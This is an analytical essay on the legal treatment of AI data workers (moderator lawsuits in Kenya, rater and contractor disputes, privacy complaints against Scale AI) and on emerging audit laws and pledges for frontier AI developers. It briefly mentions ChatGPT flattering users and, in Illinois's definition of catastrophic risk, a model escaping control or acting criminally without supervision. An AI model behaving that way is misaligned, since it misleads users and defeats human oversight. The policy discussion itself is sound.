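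Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with overseers in fields such as medicines, energy and transport. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. A public register would be a modest first step. For each serious finding, it could list when the assessor reported it, when the developer replied, whether the developer had made a change, and who had checked the change. Technical details could stay private until they were safe to publish.

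A register like this would also show how many of the 154 apparently unanswered findings had led to private fixes. A developer that had fixed most of them could easily prove it. The register would need to include every finding, even those under an exit clause, because companies could otherwise make their record look better by leaving out the worst ones.

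## What court and regulator cases establish about contracted workers

Moderators usually have to go to court to get their treatment paid for. A public register could show which warnings developers had ignored, but it would not provide that money. Courts can also make companies produce documents and defend their statements under cross-examination, which interviewers cannot do. But most cases about AI's contracted workers are unfinished, so they have produced many allegations and few findings.

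The main dispute is over which company counts as the workers' employer and which owes them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. These can be different companies. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit on behalf of more than 10,000 American moderators who had worked for its vendors. The moderators argued that Facebook kept enough control over the work to be responsible for its dangers. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on their argument.

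### The Kenyan moderators

Sama brought Daniel Motaung from South Africa to Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta over working conditions, on behalf of himself and other moderators. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and making its moderators redundant. A group of moderators that grew to about 185 then sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the vendor taking over the work. They said the redundancies were a sham and retaliation for Motaung's suit. According to MyJoyOnline, they also said they had lost their jobs for trying to organise a union and that Majorel would not consider them for the same roles.

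Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it neither resided nor traded in Kenya, and that the moderators' contracts named Sama as their employer. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, pointed out that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya and said that Meta pays the country's digital service tax. Sama said it had consulted the moderators and needed no criteria for choosing whom to lay off because it was abolishing all their positions.

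In June 2023 a labour court judge, Byram Ongaya, found that Meta was the "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided the software moderators used, set the rules, supervised performance with digital tools and calculated each person's pay from the results. Sama recruited and trained people, ran the office and managed personnel. Nobody had shown him the outsourcing contract, so he judged the companies by their conduct. Sama had also alleged that another, unidentified contractor stood between it and Meta.

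Three judges of Kenya's Court of Appeal set this ruling aside completely in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), though news articles still cite it. They held that Ongaya, who was only deciding what should happen until the trial, should not have settled disputed facts before both sides had presented their evidence. They did not rule out that Meta was the employer. On the same day, the court rejected Meta's attempt to keep the moderators' claims out of Kenya.

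| Date | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February and April 2023 | Meta must remain in both suits | Meta lost its appeals in September 2024 |
| June 2023 | Meta is the principal employer; the companies must extend contracts and provide psychiatric care | The Court of Appeal set it aside in September 2024 |
| December 2023 | Meta is not in contempt of court | The moderators continued their suit after settlement talks had failed |
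| 2025 | The case need not wait for Meta's petition to the Supreme Court | The labour court postponed further rulings in February 2026 |
| April 2026 | Witnesses for Meta and Sama must face cross-examination | The parties awaited a hearing date |

The April 2026 order could produce the best evidence so far about who controlled the work. According to Capital Business's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to answer questions about her sworn statement. The moderators dispute her claims that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition.

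Meta can reasonably argue that buying a service does not make it an employer. A supermarket can specify how a supplier packs its apples, and reject bad boxes, without employing the packers. But if Meta's software timed each moderator and the results determined that person's pay, Meta was acting much more like a supervisor. Its defence would be stronger if it only sent Sama a monthly score for the whole team.

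The moderators might also establish a duty of care without proving that Meta employed them. Ongaya had distinguished an employer's obligations from those that Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act places on whoever owns a workplace, and he treated Meta's software as a digital workplace. His findings have no force now, but the moderators can still make that argument at trial. They also have more medical evidence. Sama's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they had produced only one medical report, for a case of insomnia, but a psychiatrist has since diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD.

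The amount at stake is unclear. AP reported that the moderators wanted $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they were asking for KSh 1 million each (about $7,750). The moderators are claiming several kinds of damages, so the lower figure may be incomplete. But the plaintiffs in a separate Kenyan suit over hateful posts about Ethiopia also asked for about $1.6 billion, and press reports may have confused the two suits. Another 30 former moderators have sued for KSh 3.6 billion, or KSh 120 million each, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

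The delay has harmed everyone except perhaps Meta. One of the moderators, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. The 2023 orders also affected people who were not suing. Majorel said the orders prevented it from moderating content and that it had dismissed more than 200 staff as a result.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

In August 2025, GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who had worked on Google's AI products, according to WIRED. Some had raised concerns about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to organise. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers.

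US law generally bars companies from dismissing employees for complaining together about their pay, even if they have no union. The raters therefore had a possible claim against GlobalLogic whether or not Google was also their employer. But GlobalLogic cannot make Google pay more for the work or keep a project open. If Google was a joint employer, it could share liability for illegal dismissals and could be required to negotiate with a union.

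Two companies are joint employers if both control essential terms such as pay, hours and dismissal. Under the board's 2020 rule, each must exercise "substantial direct and immediate control". A broader 2023 rule, which a federal court in Texas struck down in March 2024, would have counted powers that a company had reserved but never used. For example, if Google's contract allowed it to remove any rater from a project but GlobalLogic made every such decision, Google's unused power would have counted under the 2023 rule but would not be enough under the 2020 rule.

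The US National Labor Relations Board treated Google as a joint employer of YouTube Music workers hired through Cognizant in Texas, and ruled in January 2024 that Google had illegally refused to bargain with them. Cognizant's contract then ended, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that there was no longer a live dispute. A client can therefore avoid bargaining if its contract with the vendor ends before the courts decide the case.

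### Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

GlobalLogic's raters at least had an employer. Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor treat most of their workers as independent contractors, and workers have sued all three, alleging that they should have been employees. The companies are based in San Francisco. Under California's usual test, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor must prove all of the following:

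- the worker is free from the company's control;
- the work is outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

On the question of control, Scale told the Dutch research organisation SOMO that contributors to its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work. Many workers value this freedom, but a contributor who can log off at any time may still have to follow detailed instructions under a time limit. The second condition looks harder for the vendors to meet, because they sell data work. Their best answer is probably that they only run a marketplace where experts find clients.

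The result can change what a worker earns. Suppose a Californian rater gets $400 for 20 paid hours and spends another six on unpaid training. If she is an employee, the vendor owes her at least the state minimum wage for those six hours, or about $101 at the 2026 rate of $16.90 an hour. Few lawyers would take a case over $101, so workers need to be able to sue as a group. Some contracts prevent this. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation into a platform, used by Google, that made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

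Outlier contractors sued Scale in January 2025, alleging that writing and rating material about violence, suicide and child abuse had given them conditions such as depression and PTSD, and that Scale had failed to protect them. Scale said it followed the law, warned people about sensitive content and let them opt out.

Winning employee status could make it harder for workers to sue over psychological injury. In California, employees hurt at work must normally use workers' compensation, which does not require them to prove fault but limits what they can recover. A contractor can sue for negligence without that limit, but must prove that the company was careless. Workers who seek both back pay and damages for psychological injury may therefore have to make conflicting arguments.

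The US Department of Labor investigated Scale's compliance with federal wage law and dropped the inquiry in May 2025. Ending the inquiry did not decide the private suits, in which workers can rely on California's stricter test for contractor status. Wage suits often settle before a judge rules on who is an employee, so even a large settlement may leave the law unclear for later workers.

### Using data protection law to get evidence

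Workers have to show what they agreed to and what the company knew, and many lack the documents. This is partly why the African moderators requested their records under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Three had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, a French company that took over Majorel, and two had worked for Sama.

Tighanimine and colleagues describe a slow process that ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Sama gave the workers an email address for its data protection officer. Teleperformance used an online form that did not let them request everything at once, and it sent one worker a broken link. Sama first sent one moderator a non-disclosure agreement that was missing a page and, with it, eight of the 17 clauses. One Teleperformance worker never received a contract.

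The documents they did get are useful evidence about the duty to warn. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer service representative" after telling the worker that the job would involve only translation. Sama's description of another moderator's duties did not mention content moderation or traumatic material, though it referred to reports of "potentially abusive content". A court could reasonably conclude that neither company told the moderator enough about the risk for them to accept it.

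Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and company operations, and lasted for five years after the job ended. Sama could claim money and ask a court to order a worker to stay silent. Tighanimine and colleagues think the agreements would stop workers from discussing hours, tasks and performance standards, which they need to do to organise a union.

The same papers may help Meta argue that it was not the employer, because they show the vendors hiring people in their own names. Records of daily supervision would reveal more about who the employer was. The moderators sent their requests to the vendors, but Meta's Irish company is inside the European Union, so other moderators could ask it directly for any performance data it holds about them. They would need to ask quickly, because Teleperformance said it deletes appraisals, attendance records and similar data once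 a former employee's account has been inactive for 12 or 20 months, and the Kenyan suits have already lasted much longer than that.

### Tracking and identity checks on Outlier

The Austrian privacy group noyb used the same regulation to challenge data collection. On October 27, 2026, it filed two complaints against Scale AI in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000, but the complaints do not establish how many of those workers Scale tracked.

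The allegations cover three practices. First, noyb says that trackers from outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, ran while people worked. The French complaint alleges that the tool Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Second, workers had to verify their identity repeatedly with official documents and video of their faces. Third, four workers asked for their data and got no answer.

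Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that they require contributors' consent, and that it needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. Vendors do face fraud, and an identity check can stop someone from passing an expert's entry test and then selling the account, but preventing fraud does not clearly require a tracker from TikTok.

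Outlier's August notice about a separate screen-monitoring tool, examined in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), also complicates Scale's point about consent. On some projects the tool captures the screen about once a minute, and contributors have to switch it on themselves. But the notice gives Scale's legal basis as its "legitimate interests", not consent, so the company must show that its needs outweigh the worker's rights. Contributors who refuse the monitoring cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

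By early November no regulator had found that Scale broke the law. The GDPR's maximum fine for serious breaches is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Four percent of Scale's reported 2024 revenue would be about $35 million. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, asks whether regulators will fine a company with no base in the European Union. They can, because the regulation covers foreign companies that monitor people there, but collecting the money may be difficult. Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, has disputed European regulators' authority since they fined it in 2022. Scale has more reason than Clearview to cooperate if it wants to keep recruiting European experts.

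### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Companies owe duties both to their users and to the people who check their products, and these duties sometimes conflict. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) revealed that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what a user wants from a prompt, then rate and criticise several possible answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT flatter people less.

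The contractors do not see usernames, but some see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI said it first runs conversations through software that removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

Two users then filed a proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled people about their privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. Users can stop OpenAI from training on their ChatGPT conversations, which should help the company's defence. A court may have to decide whether ordinary users would understand from a setting about improving the model that a stranger might read their messages. OpenAI could have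 largely avoided this question by explaining that beside the setting.

Real conversations are useful because raters who see only invented prompts may never learn how a lonely person talks to a chatbot, and the model may then respond badly to such people. The contractors who read those conversations also need protection. OpenAI's guide tells contractors to escalate tasks with possible safety concerns, but someone who flags a suicidal message cannot contact the user and may never find out whether anyone helped.

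Measures that protect users can be hard on workers, and vice versa. A strict non-disclosure agreement stops a contractor from gossiping about a user's divorce, but one that is too broad also stops them from describing the job to a therapist. Removing all personal details protects the user but may hide that the user is 14. Monitoring can harm both groups. A vendor that captured contractors' screens every minute during this kind of work would be watching its own staff and making extra copies of users' private messages.

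### Clients' power and union action

Legal responsibility often stops at the vendor, even when its clients have economic power over it. Silva's research for SOMO found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data-work companies. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Individual clients have accounted for between 14 and 48 percent of some vendors' revenue. The research relies on public information, so it probably misses some suppliers. It also contains little about the wording of contracts, which the companies keep private. Its evidence of the clients' influence comes mainly from what happened when they changed suppliers.

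The Appen case shows most clearly that raters can win a rise from their vendor and still lose the work when the client leaves. In 2023, Appen's American raters on a Google project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after workers complained and organised with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. Google, which provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, ended its contract the following year. It said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to other suppliers. Companies change suppliers for many reasons, so this does not prove that Google was punishing the raters.

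A client can also gain influence by investing in its contractor. In June 2025 Meta announced that it was buying 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, then moved to cut ties. A month later Scale announced that it was cutting 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. Owning shares in a company does not normally make an investor the employer of that company's workers, but Meta's stake may make it harder for Meta to argue that it knows nothing about the conditions of Scale's workers.

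Unions have put pressure on vendors and clients at the same time. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike for union recognition, higher pay and better leave and redundancy terms. Covalen can recognise a union without Meta's permission, but it may struggle to afford large pay rises unless Meta pays it more. Moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, which could make it harder for a client to avoid a dispute by moving the work abroad.

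### Platform-work laws

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires national law to presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the worker. A platform that disputes this has to prove otherwise. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to foreign platforms when people do the work in the European Union.

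An Outlier contributor in Lyon could therefore benefit, but a moderator in Nairobi could not, even if the client were European. The directive would do little for Covalen's workers, who already have an employer, and it does not make a vendor's client responsible for workers' pay. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. That could matter on Outlier, where automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, according to its screen-monitoring notice. The directive also bans platforms from identifying workers by searching a database of faces, but allows them to compare a worker's selfie with their identity document.

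The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been working on rules that could reach further. In June 2025 its members chose to draft a binding convention on platform work, with a recommendation to explain it, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so the data workers with the weakest protection would gain little if their governments failed to ratify or enforce it.

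Kenya's government has been moving in the opposite direction. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, introduced in the Senate in 2024, would make outsourcing firms answer for their workers' claims and protect the firms' clients from being sued. Its supporters want to attract employers to a country with many unemployed graduates, and they are right that foreign clients can easily take their work elsewhere. But the outsourcing firm often has less money than the client and less control over the work. A narrower law could make the outsourcing firm liable for wages and dismissals while keeping the client liable for dangers it creates, such as a quota that forces moderators to watch violent videos all day. New laws do not normally apply to earlier events, so the bill should affect the moderators already suing Meta less than future moderators.

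## What laws and pledges require of outside review

Laws on platform work cover the terms on which vendors engage data workers, while newer laws and pledges cover outside review of AI developers. Illinois has the only US law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an outside audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the requirement starts in 2028. Most of the other US laws either regulate who may act as a reviewer or require developers to describe any outside review they choose to have.

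### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, the act requires "large frontier developers" to hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, a document it must publish on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act lists the subjects that the framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that skipped a demanding test it had promised, even once, could therefore get a worse report than one that promised only an easy test and ran it.

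Auditors can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the act. The developer can require them to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or use unreleased models, so they might see less of a company than an embedded assessor does by agreement.

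The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly bars an auditor from owning the developer's shares. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing the company. The act also allows an auditor to seek work from the same developer the next year.

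The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted version. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence, although a lawsuit could force the developer to produce it.

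The report must list the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. System cards rarely credit individual assessors in this way.

If an auditor finds that a developer released a model without running a biological test the developer had promised in its framework, the auditor's report must describe the lapse, the reason for it and any recommendations. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act does not require the developer to withdraw the model or follow the auditor's advice, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

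### California and Connecticut

Illinois modelled much of its act on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Those two laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework, and California's framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors. Neither law requires an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

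California added two laws in September 2026. The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government designates or licenses to check AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result.

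SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO. In August, the legislature removed provisions that would have created a commission and had the state develop safety standards, according to the software industry group BSA. Developers still have one reason under the law to hire an IVO voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

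The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI system's compliance with California law to register, starting January 1, 2029. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor cannot assign someone to an audit if that person worked on its subject for the same client in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors cannot negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for a year afterwards, but the enacted law lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

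AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to tell the client which matters it could not assess and where it lacked sufficient access. It does not require anyone to publish the report, and its penalties apply to auditors who break the rules, not to clients with bad results.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check companies' AI systems. The pilot is voluntary for those companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil suit. Unlike the Illinois audit, the pilot covers AI systems in use and applies risk standards set by the state.

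Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. This is plausible because a legislature can more easily require audits once it has a list of people allowed to do them. But California could instead end up with a register of auditors whom few developers need to hire.

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. An appendix quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The code makes exceptions for a model at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

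The evaluations follow model releases rather than an annual schedule, and the developer reports on them to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. A bad test result does not itself lead to a fine, but a developer that breaches the AI Act's rules for these models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

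### The White House Accord and the federal bills

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against.

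The accord will bring in auditors a year before Illinois does, and it covers the largest American developers. But signing is voluntary, and companies can withdraw. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as endorsing self-regulation and think it could degrade independent verification.

Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require developers to hire federally licensed IVOs for audits twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, a power Illinois did not give its officials.

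| Instrument | Who must undergo review | Reviewer | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | Published report with redactions; fines for violations |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Any assessor the developer uses | Developer describes its use of assessors |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | State-designated IVO | Audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
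| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditor | Report to the client |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | One of up to five approved IVOs | Support for the company in a civil suit |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluator | Report to the AI Office; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by pledge | Outside auditor, hired by the end of 2026 | No fine, since the pledge is voluntary |
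| Great American AI Act (draft, not law) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Federally licensed IVO | Depends on the final text |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill, not law) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Federally licensed IVO | Government could block dangerous models under the revised version |

### How verification organisations could work

All the enacted laws that deal with payment let the company under review pay its reviewer directly, and Illinois also lets the company choose the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues want to end both practices. They compare the present arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

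In this design, a licensing body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what work. An IVO licensed to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking ability. The licensing body would inspect a random sample of each IVO's work, along with high-stakes assessments and any that drew credible complaints, and could revoke licences.

A separate fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies and assign the work. To bid, an IVO would submit a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. The fund would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and could rotate work among the qualified bidders. A company could object to an IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. This process is more selective than the lottery that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat.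 The selectivity makes sense because the jobs differ so much, but it gives the fund's managers more discretion.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that six developers each need a $3 million assessment and the fund adds 25 percent for repeat tests and administration. The fund then needs $22.5 million a year. If the developers share this equally, each pays $3.75 million, which is 0.75 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. If they instead pay in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue is $100 billion, the same company pays $112,500.

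The fund would pay an IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of whether the result was favourable or how many faults it found. An arbitrator could order a company to provide evidence. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by refusing to cooperate.

Outside review will last only if companies are required to fund it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, has more secure funding because US law requires those companies to pay for it.

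Individual reviewers would need accreditation too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing them the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, sometimes by slipping a simulated case into their ordinary work. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certification and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a reviewer's certification.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to include a rating of how much confidence it provides, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can judge only a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. The Illinois act does not specify a level, so readers may assume that a signed audit gives more assurance than it does.

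### Objections and replies

Developers could capture the review system. Illinois lawmakers amended their bill partly to address concerns from Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Under SB 813, California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers are worth consulting because they know how the systems work and may expose one another's excuses, and the groups must also include safety experts. Letting a company choose its own auditor every year is a bigger danger, which a central fund would address directly.

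Reviewers are also in short supply, but Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois act, said that boutique firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. He is probably right about much of the work the act requires, since accountants routinely check whether a company followed its written procedures. They would need help to judge whether a test for deception was any good, and the act requires auditors to have experience of working with frontier safety experts. Qualified auditors would run out much sooner if a law required them to decide whether a model was safe.

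BSA argues that it is too early for a single state to create its own framework for independent verification organizations. It represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its concern about duplicated work is reasonable. Illinois partly addresses this concern by letting a developer comply through an equivalent federal regime, provided it also requires outside audits. California tells its agency to accept existing reports where practicable. Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois act because the revenue threshold excludes small companies.

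Standards are also immature. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk-management standards were written for systems with narrow uses. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial accounts but barely exist for frontier AI. The usual response is to start with what auditors can already check and add duties as methods improve. Illinois has in effect done this by having auditors check compliance. This also keeps an annual audit from going out of date too quickly. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so the results of testing one model soon apply to an old product.

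Kalkar and colleagues object mainly to the focus on catastrophe. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not qualify. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" of similar size.

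Defenders of the narrow focus can reply that courts and consumer protection agencies already deal with ordinary harms but are poorly equipped to prevent a rare disaster. A short list of risks also makes better use of the few people who can assess them. Some of Kalkar's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain from a wider remit. Even so, a law that concentrates on catastrophe will give people little help with the failures they are most likely to encounter.

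### Who is protected for speaking up

The Illinois act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling state or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They can also tell a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law.

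The protection does not mention contractors, a vendor's data workers or outside assessors. A vendor's rater might, for example, see an unreleased model give workable instructions for a weapon. The act lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but instructions that have not yet hurt anyone may not qualify. The act also does not stop the vendor from dismissing the rater or enforcing a non-disclosure agreement.

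The act also doesn't protect covered employees who take a concern to an outside assessor. They could lose their jobs for doing so; OpenAI dismissed three researchers over alleged leaks to METR.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in managing critical risks as employees under its whistleblower protections. The later SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities. AB 1405 will protect registered auditors' staff who report violations by the auditor, but not those who report the developer.

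The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. A data worker at a vendor in Lyon could therefore have protection that a rater in Chicago lacks. A moderator in Nairobi would find it harder to rely on the directive against a local employer.

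Employees are easier to protect because the law already defines them and gives them remedies, such as getting their jobs back. Legislators may also worry that thousands of short-term workers with little context would send in mistaken reports. The Illinois act already addresses this problem for employees by requiring them to have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or a violation, and the same test would work for contractors.

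### Researchers nobody invited

Independent researchers often test a chatbot without asking its developer. They might send it thousands of automated questions to see how often it gives dangerous medical advice. If the terms of service forbid this, the developer can close their accounts and may threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions.

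The Illinois act and California's two new laws do not give outside researchers a legal safe harbor. The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy does not bind private companies, and a study of medical advice may not count as security research.

Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models or publishing what they find. The promise covers only evaluators who meet conditions such as protecting users' data and following the developer's procedure for reporting faults. It comes closest to a safe harbour among these instruments, but it mainly helps people who have applied for and received access.

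Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a "liability gap". For instance, if a careless researcher published users' private messages, those users should still be able to sue. The Great American AI Act would go further and make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. People harmed because an IVO carelessly missed an obvious danger could not sue it. This immunity would not cover unlicensed researchers, so one who found the same danger could still face a lawsuit.

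### What these rules require for data workers

The Illinois act, SB 813 and AB 1405 set no conditions for the data workers behind a model. They do not mention raters' pay, limits on disturbing material, counselling or the right to challenge an instruction. The EU code's terms on external evaluation cover model testing, and the White House deadlines cover safety teams, auditors and internal controls. Kalkar and colleagues' summaries of Connecticut's pilot and the federal proposals list no labour conditions either.

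Data work affects the safety of AI systems. If raters have two minutes to judge whether an answer about chest pain is dangerous, the reward model may be trained on guesses, and an auditor who never asks about the raters could miss the cause of a fault. Legislators may nonetheless see wages and working conditions as a matter for employment law, and keeping a safety audit short has some merit.

Auditors under the Illinois act have limited room to examine outside labour. They must assess a developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make employees and contractors comply with the act. If a developer's framework relied on a vendor's raters to check a safeguard, an auditor could reasonably ask what instructions and how much time the raters were given. California's agency can consult labour organisations when it sets the criteria for IVOs.

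Kalkar and colleagues list labour practices among the facts that only developers can supply but that they rarely report. When large developers release a model, Illinois already requires them to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. The legislature could also require them to disclose which vendors supplied the raters and what the raters earned.
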